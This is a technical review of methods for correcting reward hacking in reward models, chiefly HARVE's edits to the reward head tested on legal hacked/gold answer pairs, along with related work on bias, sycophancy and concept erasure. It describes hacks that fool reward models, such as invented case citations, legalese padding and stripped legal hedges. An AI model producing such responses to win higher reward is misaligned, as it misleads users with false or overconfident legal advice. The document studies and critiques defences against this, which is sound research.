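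According to the HARVE paper, six of the eight kinds of legal hack come from a language model, while legalese padding and citation inflation come from existing benchmarks. Reviewers accepted, revised or rejected each pair, requiring a correct gold response and a hacked response with one main flaw and about the same length, structure and tone. The hacked responses have on average 1.01 times as many words as the gold ones, so a reward model can't do well or badly on these pairs just by favoring longer or shorter responses.

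The paired responses match less closely in tokens, the units the network processes, than in words. In the training pairs for citation inflation, the word counts were almost equal, but the hacked responses were 28 to 43 tokens longer on average, depending on the reward model. This is probably because case names, volume numbers and dates split into many tokens. Most of the hedge-stripping pairs differed by five tokens or fewer.

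The pairs are also hard to restrict to a single flaw. In one of HARVE's own examples, a tenant with unreliable heating and recurring mould has withheld a month's rent and faces eviction. The question is about defences, procedural steps and the factors a court will consider. The hacked response cites an apparently invented Pennsylvania case and a section of the California code, although only one state's law would apply. But it also leaves out most of the procedural steps in the gold response, such as filing a court response on time and attending hearings. A reward model could score the gold response higher because it is more complete, even if false citations had no effect on the model's scores.

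Before editing, the eight reward models had gold-preference rates between 67.5% and 84.1%, where random guessing would give 50%. The lowest rate for any one kind of hack was 21.4% (15 of 70 test pairs), on hedge stripping. This fits the earlier finding by Fein and colleagues that newer reward models nearly always score a direct answer above a hedged one. In law this preference is harmful, because "the court will probably enforce the clause" may be right where "the court will enforce the clause" is wrong.

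The team split the benchmark into 157 training pairs, 79 development pairs for choosing the edit strength, and 967 test pairs. All the LLMBar pairs are in the test set, so the team built the edit without them.

### The algorithm

HARVE builds a separate edit for each reward model in six steps:

1. Score the training pairs with the unedited model and pick the three or four legal kinds with the lowest gold-preference rates. These are the target kinds.
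2. Within each target kind k, keep only the fooled pairs.
3. Average the shift from gold to hacked over those pairs, m_k = average of (h_hacked − h_gold), and scale it to length one. This gives the hacking direction v_k.
4. Stack the three or four directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
5. Use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factor a matrix, to write V = U S Rᵀ. The columns of U have length one, are perpendicular to each other, and span the same subspace as the hacking directions.
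6. Replace the reward head with w′ = w − α U Uᵀ w, where α is the edit strength.

The SVD serves the same purpose here as the Gram-Schmidt procedure in the edits by Fein and colleagues. If both keep the whole subspace, they produce the same edit.

U Uᵀ w is the part of w that lies in the hacking subspace. If we call this vector p, the edited score is

r′ = r − α (p · h)

The edited model's score is the old model's score minus a penalty computed from one fixed vector, however many hacking directions there are. The reward heads in the study have between 1,024 and 6,144 weights, but the edit can change them only within a subspace of three or four dimensions.

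The 31 hacking directions across the eight reward models are computed from an average of only 9.1 fooled pairs each. Sixteen use fewer than ten pairs, and four use only three. If the peculiarities of individual pairs are independent, averaging shrinks them by a factor of only 1.7 with three pairs and 4.5 with twenty. A direction computed from three pairs may therefore reflect the particular legal questions in those pairs as much as a kind of hack.

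The first step makes this worse for good reward models because it picks three or four kinds of hacking no matter how well the model does. InternLM2-20B, the largest model in the study, correctly ranked 17 of its 20 training pairs for legalese padding. HARVE still targeted that kind and built the direction from the three pairs the model got wrong.

### What the filter guarantees

HARVE tested the second step by measuring the cosine between w and the average shift from gold to hacked. The cosine averaged −0.05 when the shift was computed from all the training pairs and +0.24 when it was computed from fooled pairs only. The paper concludes that fooled pairs better isolate the direction that the reward model rewards.

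But the filter makes a positive cosine certain. In a fooled pair the hacked response scores higher, so

w · (h_hacked − h_gold) > 0

and an average of positive numbers is positive. The +0.24 could not have been negative, whatever hacking looks like in the hidden space. Some rise was also to be expected, since the pairs that the filter drops are those where this product is zero or negative. The cosine rose for 30 of the 31 directions. The exception was hedge stripping in GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, where all 20 pairs were fooled and the filter had nothing to remove.

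Only the size of the cosine could tell us something, and for that we need to know what the filter would produce from noise. Suppose that the shifts were random, with equal variation along k perpendicular directions, one of them parallel to w. Averaging n shifts that happened to have a positive product with w would give a cosine of roughly

0.8 / √(0.64 + (k − 1)/n)

With nine pairs, this is 0.04 if k is 4,096, but 0.23 if k is 100. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the realistic number of directions is well below 4,096, though nobody has estimated it for these pairs. The team could measure the filter's effect by randomly swapping the gold and hacked labels, keeping the "fooled" pairs as before, and recomputing the cosine. Only the amount by which the original cosine exceeds the new one would be evidence about hacking.

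Keeping only fooled pairs ensures that the edit lowers the hacked response's lead on the average fooled pair. When InternLM2-20B's directions come from all the training pairs instead, their cosine with w averages −0.28, so the shift from gold to hacked usually lowers the score. Removing such a direction would remove a correct penalty, and an edit strength of 2 would turn the penalty into a reward.

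The edit applies to every response, including those the model already scored well. A correctly ranked pair keeps its order only if the penalty α (p · h) doesn't lower the gold response's score too much. The construction doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked on the test set.

### Edit strengths above 1

The team tried strengths from 0 to 3 and chose one for each reward model, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. All are above 1, so the edits reverse the sensitivity to every hacking direction rather than remove it. A shift that used to add one point to the score now subtracts 0.1 points at a strength of 1.10 and 1.5 points at 2.50.

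A strength above 1 can correct more of the fooled pairs. At exactly 1, the hacked response's average lead in the fooled training pairs of each target kind falls to zero, but individual leads can end up above or below zero. Suppose the hacked response leads by 1, 2 and 3 points in three fooled pairs, and the hacking subspace contributes 2 points to each lead. At a strength of 1, the leads become −1, 0 and 1, so only one pair is clearly corrected. At 1.6, they become −2.2, −1.2 and −0.2, so the gold response scores higher in all three.

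However, the reversed sensitivity is a new bias. A reward model that used to favour unhedged legal answers may now favour hedged ones, even when the law is settled and the hedge is wrong. The hedge-stripping pairs can't detect this because the hacked response always has fewer hedges. The safety-disclaimer pairs are a partial check because their hacked responses are overcautious. A better check would use pairs in which the gold response is rightly certain and the hacked response adds needless doubt.

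Combining several directions can also make the edited head lower the score for correctness. Suppose a hidden space has three dimensions, correctness, polish and relevance, and w = (1, 0.8, 1). One kind of hack makes responses less correct and more polished, with a shift of (−1, 2, 0), which raises the score by 0.6. Another only adds polish, with a shift of (0, 1, 0), which raises it by 0.8. These two shifts span the plane of correctness and polish. Editing at a strength of 1.5 changes the head to (−0.5, −0.4, 1). The two kinds of hack now lower the score by 0.3 and 0.4, so the edit appears to work on the hacks it targets. But the weight on correctness is now negative, so a more correct response scores lower.

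A real reward model has thousands of dimensions, and its sensitivity to correctness is probably spread over many of them, so an edit in three or four dimensions should do less damage than in this example. But the example does show that an edit can correct every targeted hack and still make the reward model worse in general.

The choice of strength therefore depends on how well the team could detect such damage. The development set has about ten pairs of each legal kind, or 30 to 40 for the target kinds, so a single pair changes the measured rate by around three points. To check general ability, the team also measured accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split, and chose a strength that balanced this accuracy against the measured rate. An appendix describes RM-Bench as an out-of-sample test, but the curves the team used to pick the strengths include RM-Bench accuracy, so the RM-Bench results are probably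 somewhat inflated. In *BIASREDUCER*, a later method with the same first and last author, Liu and colleagues instead set the strength using held-out pairs of ordinary preference data, and rule out any strength that lowers accuracy on them by more than two points.

### Results

HARVE raised the gold-preference rate on the target kinds in all eight reward models. The gains ranged from 10.5 points for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the model Nadaf examined, to 32.3 points for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B. Three or four kinds contain 200 to 280 test pairs, so these gains are far too large to be chance.

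The paper's summary of these results doesn't match its own table, whose rows are the better guide. In the text, the average gain on the target kinds is 21.1 points, but the table's eight rows average about 24. For RM-Bench, the figures are 2.4 and about 5.3. According to the text, the rates on non-target kinds rose in all eight models, but in the table they fell in three. The text understates the method's success in the first two cases and overstates it in the third, so the discrepancies may be left over from an earlier draft.

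A separate experiment in the same paper removed the full hacking directions from each model. The average gain on the target kinds was lower, at 16.7 points, possibly because the edit strengths differed. The table below also shows the number of fooled pairs used for each edit and the net share of the model's failures on the target kinds that the edit corrected, calculated from the rates.

| Reward model | Fooled pairs used | Target kinds, before → after | Failures corrected | Change on non-target kinds |
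|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 48 | 52.2% → 80.1% | 58% | +1.8 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46 | 58.9% → 78.6% | 48% | +1.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 43 | 45.7% → 73.0% | 50% | +4.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 23 | 73.9% → 84.8% | 42% | +3.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 37 | 68.0% → 81.0% | 41% | +2.6 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 33 | 58.2% → 72.0% | 33% | +2.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 66.0% → 78.2% | 36% | +0.7 |
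| InternLM2-20B | 21 | 73.3% → 81.9% | 32% | +1.1 |

The edit corrected between about a third and three fifths of the failures. The share was largest in the three models that supplied the most fooled pairs, perhaps because their directions were less noisy. But these are also three of the four smallest models, so the reason could instead be that smaller models have simpler faults.

In this experiment, the non-target rates rose in all eight models, as reported. But they averaged 90% before editing, which is too high to include the LLMBar pairs. FsfairX, for example, started at 89% here, but its results by category in a later paper, *RewardExplainer*, imply a rate of about 74% over all the pairs outside its target kinds. The small rises probably cover only the legal pairs, on which the unedited models already made few errors.

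The edited models also have some clear losses. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the maths part of RM-Bench fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. A reversed sensitivity could do this kind of damage, since nothing in the legal training pairs protects whatever the model uses to judge maths. The average gain on RM-Bench depends heavily on one model. RM-Mistral-7B gained 20.65 points, about half of the total for all eight models, while the other seven gained about 3 points on average.

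Even the gains on RM-Bench don't clearly show that the edit preserved the model's ability, because they are on the hard split, where a model can score well just by preferring plainer responses. HARVE's edit strengths are all above 1, and its hacking directions overlap with a general style direction, so the edit could have created such a preference. Accuracy on the easy split would show whether it did. If RM-Mistral-7B gained 20 points on the hard split and lost 20 on the easy one, the edit would only have replaced one bias with another.

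There is better evidence that the edit transfers to legal questions it wasn't built from. The team chose the target kinds and estimated the directions using only the training pairs, then measured the gains on different questions. But the training and test pairs were produced the same way, and a language model may leave traces unrelated to law when it alters a gold response. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues reserve a separate coordinate for changes that all their rewritten texts share. HARVE has no such safeguard, so part of its gain could come from penalising these traces. Testing it on hacked responses by a different writer would show whether this is the case.

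The HARVE paper lists several limits. The method requires access to the reward head and the hidden states, so it can't be applied to closed models or to models that write out a verdict. Its success may depend on how well the small set of examples covers the hacks that matter, and no benchmark can include every real failure. The paper also doesn't test what happens when someone trains or filters a policy with an edited model.

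### The comparison with fine-tuning

An alternative to editing a reward model is to train it further on the same examples. The HARVE paper compares the two approaches, using LoRA for the training, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. One version of each reward model was trained on the 157 RewardHackBench training pairs and 471 ordinary preference pairs, and another on the same 157 pairs and 785 ordinary ones. HARVE beat the better of the two versions by an average of 13.7 points on the target kinds, though fine-tuning sometimes did better on individual non-target kinds.

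This comparison was an easy test for HARVE. With at most 942 pairs, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, the fine-tuned models received fewer than 180 updates, at a low learning rate of 0.000005. The team also froze the reward head, the only part that HARVE changes. In principle, the backbone can compensate for a faulty head by changing the hidden states, but this is less direct than correcting the head's weights. The fine-tuning data also covered all eight legal kinds and a majority of ordinary pairs, whereas HARVE targeted the kinds on which the team compared the two methods.

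*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included two of the HARVE researchers, provides some evidence about stronger fine-tuning. The team trained a language model to describe which features of a response raise a given reward model's score, and selected descriptions of features that have little to do with quality, such as padding or a more prestigious tone. They used GPT-4o to add these features to the rejected responses in ordinary preference pairs, then trained the reward model on the altered pairs to still score those responses lower than the preferred ones. The learning rate was four times that of HARVE's baselines. The training sets had 1,056 to 1,622 pairs, half altered and half ordinary, and none came from RewardHackBench.

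The next table gives gold-preference rates on the whole RewardHackBench test set. The middle column shows a control in which the reward model learned from the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Reward model | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | With altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

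Fine-tuning can thus improve results on RewardHackBench without using any of its examples. Ordinary preference data alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in each model. General ability changed little. On JudgeBench, a test of general judgement, FsfairX's score rose from 58.6% to 60.3% and RM-Mistral-7B's fell from 63.5% to 62.2%.

HARVE keeps its advantage despite these figures, because most of the gain came from the LLMBar pairs in which the hacked response answers the wrong question. FsfairX's rate on those pairs rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, and RM-Mistral-7B's from 47.4% to 74.3%. On the legal pairs as a whole, the gains come to only about 4 and 3 points. He and colleagues didn't train on legal hacks, so their results don't show how well fine-tuning would do with a higher learning rate and HARVE's own training pairs.

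The RM-Bench results in *BIASREDUCER* support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five reward models on two augmented versions of a large preference dataset, and accuracy on the hard split rose by an average of 2.0 points with one and 4.2 with the other. For RM-Mistral-7B, the rises were 7.1 and 4.4 points, well below the 20.65 that HARVE reports for its edit. The two papers may have computed the score differently, though. For the unedited GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, *BIASREDUCER* reports 25.7% on maths in the hard split, while HARVE reports 36.2%. *BIASREDUCER* doesn't test HARVE, so there is no direct comparison.

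### The missing baseline

The HARVE team could have learned more by retraining the head alone. This would use the same training pairs and the same hidden states, and look for a new head w′ that minimises

Σ −log σ(w′ · (h_gold − h_hacked)) + λ |w′ − w|²

The sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss over the training pairs. The added term penalises large departures from the old head, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the backbone is fixed, this takes very little computation. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same approach successfully on images of birds, and the penalty is added here because there are so few examples.

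Although HARVE is labelled "training-free", its edit resembles training, since both move w towards h_gold − h_hacked. If only one kind of hacking is targeted and the pairs that fool the model all have similar score gaps, a single large training step on those pairs moves w in the same direction as HARVE does. When several kinds are targeted, HARVE multiplies the sensitivity to every hacking direction by the same factor, while training can change one sensitivity a lot and another hardly at all, depending on what reduces the loss.

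The HARVE team doesn't compare its edit with Fein and colleagues' edit either, which appeared three months earlier. Comparing the two at matched strengths would show whether it is better to learn directions from a model's mistakes or from texts written to isolate a bias. Hedging would be a good first case, since both groups found a strong penalty for it. Including a retrained head in the comparison would show whether either set of directions is needed. If the retrained head corrected as many legal hacks with no greater loss elsewhere, a developer would have little reason to pick target kinds, filter pairs and compute a subspace. If it did worse, that would be good evidence that limiting the edit to a few directions keeps the head from fitting the noise in 157 examples.

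## Is sensitivity to hacking one direction or several?

HARVE removes three or four directions at once, and Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that reward hacking is multidimensional in the hidden state. But Fein and colleagues corrected length and hedging by removing one direction for each. The two results are compatible because hidden states can differ along many directions while the head responds to only one combination of them.

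### What the evidence would look like

If hacking were a single direction, every kind of hack would shift the hidden state the same way, and a direction learned from invented court cases would also correct hedge stripping. If it were a subspace, different kinds of hack would have different directions, and removing one would leave others in place. If it had no linear structure, the shift would vary so much between pairs that averaging it over some pairs would not help predict it in new pairs of the same kind. HARVE's gains on new legal pairs count against this last possibility.

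Vennemeyer and colleagues ran a test that can distinguish one direction from several, but in chat models rather than reward models. They found separate directions for the two kinds of agreement and a third for praising the user, and they could steer each behaviour without disrupting the others. An equivalent test of HARVE would edit the head with the direction for one kind of hacking at a time and measure the effect on every other kind. Liu and colleagues instead removed all of a model's target directions together, and they don't report the cosines between those directions.

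The main results include a rougher test of whether sensitivity to hacking is one direction. The edits came only from legal hacks, but the test set also includes 419 LLMBar pairs. The hacked response answers the wrong question in 226 of these pairs, and reads well but is flawed in the other 193. If there is a single hacking direction, the edits should help with both kinds.

On the wrong-question pairs, the gold-preference rate rose by an average of 5.7 points. Most of this came from RM-Mistral-7B and Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, which gained 18 and 17 points, while two models got slightly worse. On the polished but flawed pairs, the rate fell by an average of 1.1 points, and by nearly 5 in two models. The unedited models had rates of 72% to 88% on these pairs, so they had room to improve. It therefore seems unlikely that all hacks share one direction.

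### How much of a hacking direction is style?

Polish could still be part of what the legal hacks share. To check this, Liu and colleagues built a style direction for each reward model by taking gold responses from the non-target kinds and subtracting the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. They then measured the cosine between this style direction and each hacking direction.

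The cosine between the hacking and style directions averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.17 in InternLM2-20B to 0.65 in InternLM2-1.8B. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or between 0.01 and 0.03 for these models. The overlap is therefore larger than chance but partial, since a cosine of 0.40 means that 16% of a hacking direction's squared length lies along the style direction.

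It's less clear that the direction represents style. The long and short responses answer different questions, so the direction probably also reflects subject matter. Liu and colleagues argue that it captures not just length but a broader set of features, such as elaboration and confidence. They base this on the average correlation between a pair's shift along the direction and its difference in token count, which was only 0.20.

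But the benchmark's pairs have closely matched lengths, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. In the hedge-stripping pairs, for example, length barely varies. For made-up sources, where the hacked responses were about 40 tokens longer on average, the correlation was 0.74 in one model and 0.60 in another. Each correlation also appears to come from only about 20 pairs, which gives it a standard error of roughly 0.23. The direction could therefore represent length quite well and still produce an average correlation of 0.20.

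### Is the whole more than the sum of its parts?

Liu and colleagues split each hacking direction into the part along the style direction and the remainder at right angles to it. They then removed the style direction alone, the remainders alone, or the full hacking directions. The table shows the percentage-point change in the gold-preference rate on the target kinds. The sums come from the unrounded figures.

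| Reward model | Style removed | Remainder removed | Sum of the two | Full direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −4.0 | +6.0 | +2.0 | +27.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −15.4 | +3.9 | −11.4 | +19.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | +8.6 | +2.8 | +11.4 | +27.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | +6.9 | +8.0 | +10.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | +3.5 | +5.1 | +8.7 | +13.0 |
| FsfairX (8B) | −2.1 | +7.7 | +5.6 | +13.8 |
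| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +1.8 | +3.2 | +12.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 | +8.7 |
| Mean | −0.8 | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.7 |

On average, removing the full direction helped far more than the two partial edits put together. Liu and colleagues call this super-additive and conclude that hacking arises from interacting directions rather than independent biases.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. There is none in InternLM2-20B, and the effect of about three points in Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B could be chance, with fewer than 300 test pairs. The average for style is −0.8, but it would be +1.3 without InternLM2-1.8B.

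The paper doesn't give the edit strength for this experiment. It was probably 1, because for all eight models, removing the full direction helped less here than in the main results, where every strength was above 1.

### Why the parts cannot interact in the head

The score is a sum, so two directions can't interact in the head. To see this for one kind of hack, let v be its hacking direction and s the style direction, both of length one. Write c for their cosine and q for the remainder, so that

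v = c s + q, with q at right angles to s

The average shift from gold to hacked over the fooled training pairs is L v, where L is its length. The hacked responses' average lead is therefore L (w · v). At strength 1, the three edits reduce this lead by the following amounts:

- removing style: L (w · s)(s · v) = L c (w · s)
- removing the remainder: L (w · q)(q · v) / |q|² = L (w · q), because q · v = |q|²
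- removing the full direction: L (w · v) = L c (w · s) + L (w · q)

The third reduction is exactly the sum of the first two. This holds at any other strength shared by all three edits, because each reduction is proportional to the strength. It also holds for each kind of hack when several are targeted, because s is at right angles to all the remainders.

On new pairs the sum is only approximate, because their average shift may not point exactly along v. But the edits change only the head, so the experiment can't detect an interaction between features earlier in the network.

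The super-additive effect appears in the gold-preference rate, which counts only whether the gold response is ahead. Suppose the hacked responses in three fooled pairs lead by 2, 4 and 6 points, and style supplies a third of each lead. Removing style leaves leads of 1.3, 2.7 and 4 points, and removing only the remainder leaves 0.7, 1.3 and 2, so neither edit puts a gold response ahead. Removing the full direction brings all three leads to zero, where small differences between the pairs decide the order, so the gold response would come out ahead in about half of such pairs. The full edit therefore raises the rate by more than the two partial edits combined, even though their reductions in the leads add up exactly.

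HARVE's figures roughly fit this account. Removing the full directions corrected a net 44% of the failures on the target kinds, close to the 50% we would expect at strength 1.

A threshold doesn't always have this effect. If the leads followed a bell curve and each edit reduced all of them by the same amount, the gains would nearly add up. Under those assumptions, the partial edits' gains correspond to a combined reduction of 0.12 standard deviations, but the full edit's gain would need 0.49. So the linear explanation requires reductions that differ between pairs, and they do, because each pair's reduction is proportional to how far its hidden states move along the removed direction. Measuring the leads would show whether this variation is enough to explain the whole effect.

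The partial edits may also do damage that the full edit avoids. The style direction and the remainder span a plane that contains v. The direction in that plane perpendicular to v contributes nothing to the average shift in the fooled training pairs, but it may help the model rank other pairs correctly. Each partial edit changes how the head weights this perpendicular direction, which the full edit does not change. This could explain why removing InternLM2-1.8B's style direction lowered the rate by 15.4 points on the target kinds and 11.2 on the others.

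Liu and colleagues don't report the cosine between w and the style direction, which would show how much of the hacked responses' lead comes from style. According to the derivation, style's share is c (w · s) / (w · v). The average cosine is 0.40 between hacking and style directions, and 0.24 between hacking directions and w. If the cosine between w and the style direction were 0.3, style would account for half of the lead in a typical case, and if it were 0.1, a sixth.

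### How much of the head does an edit remove?

The cosines between the hacking directions and w range from 0.05 to 0.70, and the highest is for user-aligned reasoning in InternLM2-1.8B. That model has 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with w. (This is a low bar, because keeping only fooled pairs guarantees a positive cosine.)

The share of w's squared length that lies along a direction is the square of the cosine between them. At the average cosine of 0.24, the share is only 6%, but at 0.695 it is 48%. Removing the direction with a cosine of 0.695 at strength 1 would shorten w by 28% and turn it by 44 degrees. If a hacking direction pointed exactly along w, removing it would leave a head of zeros that gave every response the same score.

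The cosines also show that at least some of InternLM2-1.8B's four hacking directions share a component. Their cosines with w are 0.695, 0.629, 0.521 and 0.314, and the squares add up to 1.25. If the directions were all at right angles to each other, the squares could add up to at most 1.

That component may just mean "gets a higher score". When Liu and colleagues averaged over all the training pairs instead of only the fooled ones, the shifts for missing elements and safety disclaimers had cosines of +0.54 and −0.54 with w, respectively. In this model, then, some very different changes to a text move the hidden state substantially along w, in either direction. The training loss would encourage this, because it pushes the final hidden states of chosen and rejected responses apart along w.

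Despite the size of the edit, the model's average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split hardly changed, going from 59.6% to 59.5%. Accuracy changed more on individual parts of the split, rising from 25% to 37% on code but falling from 24% to 20% on chat and from 45% to 39% on safety prompts that should be answered.

Researchers who remove directions from a network usually include a control. *Amnesic Probing* distinguishes information that can be extracted from a model from information the model uses. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), if a model uses a property, removing it should hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and supplying it again should restore performance. The HARVE paper and its appendices contain no comparison with random directions.

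For a reward head, however, HARVE would too easily beat a control that removes random directions. Four random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions contain about 0.1% of w's squared length, so removing them would do almost nothing. A harder control would remove differences between unrelated legal answers, chosen to have the same cosines with w as the hacking directions. If removing them raised the gold-preference rate by almost as much, HARVE's gains would have little to do with hacking.

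### Can repeated removal count the directions?

In an appendix, Fein and colleagues also tried to count the directions using INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes its direction. They expected a simple bias such as length to disappear after one removal, and a complex one such as sycophancy to persist or to be hard to detect from the start.

They removed only one direction for each bias, so the results show whether one was enough, but not how many would be needed if it wasn't. The measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the range of AUC across the five reward models.

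| What the classifier separates | AUC before | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short replies | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Positions in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Hedged and direct replies | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Styles of particular language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

One direction was nearly enough to capture hedging and position in every model. Results for length varied more. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.509, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which Fein and colleagues attribute to a representation with several directions. Model style fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much like hedging, so by their own criterion a single direction captures it in those models, although they class it as complex.

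The sycophancy result needs a different reading because the classifier had to distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, whereas the direction that Fein and colleagues deleted in their main experiment separates agreement from disagreement. In the appendix text, they interpret the low AUC as a sign of redundant or multiple pathways, but in a caption they interpret it as a sign that both kinds of agreement share one direction.

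The first classifier did poorly, which suggests that the final hidden state contains little linear information about whether agreement is justified. If many directions had carried the distinction, the first classifier would have done well, and so would the next. Values below 0.5, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B's 0.38, probably come from a classifier that fitted noise in a small sample.

The models that better separated justified from unjustified agreement also tended to be less sycophantic. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest AUC (0.77) and followed the user's wrong suggestions least often, while DeBERTa had the lowest (0.49) and followed them most often. Five models are too few to establish a relationship, but one is plausible because a head can't penalise only unjustified agreement if the hidden state doesn't distinguish it from justified agreement.

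Even a full run of INLP would not have counted the directions reliably. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of rounds INLP takes can change when the same information is stored in different coordinates.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, S and N, where the sign of S determines the label and N is unrelated noise. A classifier uses the first coordinate, and removing it leaves only noise, so INLP stops after one round. Now suppose the network stores S + N and N instead. No information is lost, because the best classifier can recover S by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which means using the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only (1, 1), along which the value is S + 2N. This still predicts the label correctly 65% of the time, so INLP needs a second round.

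Jin and colleagues also ran simulations with a related task. INLP stopped after one round in all 20 runs with unmixed coordinates. When the coordinates were mixed, to five degrees, it took at least two rounds in every run. The length signal left in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B could therefore come from correlated coordinates rather than from separate representations of length.

The difference-of-means direction avoids this problem. In the mixed example, the two groups' average states still differ only in the first coordinate, so removing that one direction leaves only noise. *LEACE* proves that one such removal is enough for any yes-or-no attribute, as judged by the usual losses. By that measure, removing even sycophancy takes only one direction, at least on the data that a developer used to compute it.

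Even then, AUC can stay above 0.5 because, as He and colleagues point out, it measures ranking rather than loss. If one group's scores are 0, 0 and 3 and the other's are all 1, the averages are equal, but a random member of the second group outranks a random member of the first two times out of three. Likewise, after an edit makes the average rewards of gold and hacked responses equal, responses from one group may still score higher in most pairings.

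### Directions that carry information and the direction the head reads

However many directions carry information about hacking, the head reads only one combination of them. Let p be the part of w that lies in the hacking subspace, and let p̂ be p scaled to length one. HARVE subtracts α p from w. Since w · p̂ is the length of p, the edited head is

w′ = w − α p = w − α (w · p̂) p̂

This is the formula for removing a single direction, so an edit built from four hacking directions is the same as an edit along one well-chosen direction. We can't infer from its success that hacking takes up several dimensions, or from the success of Fein's length edit that length takes up only one. The number of directions matters more if someone later retrains the head.

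Fein and colleagues' results show that two reward models' backbones can both represent length clearly while their heads respond to it very differently. A linear classifier could tell long replies from short ones almost perfectly in both AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B, with AUCs of 0.996 and 0.999. Deleting the length direction raised accuracy on wordy correct solutions by 19 points in the first model but by only 2 in the second, from 67.7% to 69.8%.

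In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues compared two directions for each attribute, such as length or confidence. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents its input as a few active features from a learned dictionary, with one feature for each attribute. Each feature has a decoder vector, which the network adds to reconstruct its input. Editing the reward head along these decoder vectors improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, averaged over five reward models. Editing along the covariance between each feature's activity and the hidden state improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

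The covariance vector contains everything that tends to vary with the feature, while the decoder vector contains only the feature's own contribution to the reconstruction. So the heads may respond less to length itself than to other properties common in long replies. That would explain the larger gains but also make the covariance edit riskier, because some of those properties may be good reasons for a higher score.

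## Can the right edits be chosen for new data without labels?

HARVE and the edits by Fein and colleagues both use a correction that is set in advance and applied to whatever text the reward model scores. But a model that over-rewards length in chat may not do so in maths. In *BIASREDUCER*, published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues prepare separate edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each new dataset, their method chooses among these edits using only the responses and their scores, with no labels showing which responses people prefer.

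This removes only some of the guesswork, because someone still has to name the seven attributes. A hack that isn't among them, such as an invented court case, has no edit of its own.

### Tying coordinates to attributes

The method starts with 53,678 preference pairs from a public dataset. For each pair, Liu and colleagues take the difference between the two hidden states, h_chosen − h_rejected. They train an encoder that turns this difference into a list of numbers, called coordinates, and a decoder that rebuilds the difference from them.

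This has the form of a sparse autoencoder, but it is small and not very sparse. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, it has 256 coordinates and keeps the 128 largest. By comparison, the autoencoders that *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used on reward models have about 131,000 features, with roughly 34 to 50 active at a time in the early layers.

Rebuilding hidden states doesn't by itself make any coordinate stand for length. The team therefore assigns one coordinate to each attribute and adds two further training signals. One comes from natural variation: the length coordinate should correlate with the difference in word count between the two responses, and more strongly than any other coordinate does. The other comes from controlled rewrites. When a rewrite makes a response longer, the length coordinate should rise, and when a rewrite shortens it, the coordinate should fall. (Hedging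 has no rewrites and relies on natural variation alone.)

On held-out pairs, the correlation between a coordinate and its attribute averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates without the extra signals. Even 0.55 is modest, since a coordinate then accounts for about 30% of the variation in its attribute.

### One stored edit for each attribute

The team next runs the encoder on individual responses and computes C, the covariance vector between the hidden state and the attribute's coordinate. The edit is

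w′ = w − α [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

which is the same projection as before, except that C doesn't have length one. At an edit strength of 1, w′ · C = 0, so the score no longer covaries with the coordinate over the responses used to compute C. A strength above 1 reverses the sign of the covariance.

To set the strength, the method tries twelve values from 0.125 to 2. It picks the one that changes scores the most on average, provided that accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs falls by no more than two points. This rule is simpler than it looks. The edit changes the score of a response h by

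−α [(w · C) / (C · C)] (C · h)

so the average size of the change is proportional to α, and the rule always picks the largest strength that the accuracy limit allows. Nothing in it aims for a strength of 1, where the covariance disappears. If penalising an attribute costs little accuracy, the edit will reverse the model's sensitivity to it completely.

### Picking edits for a new dataset

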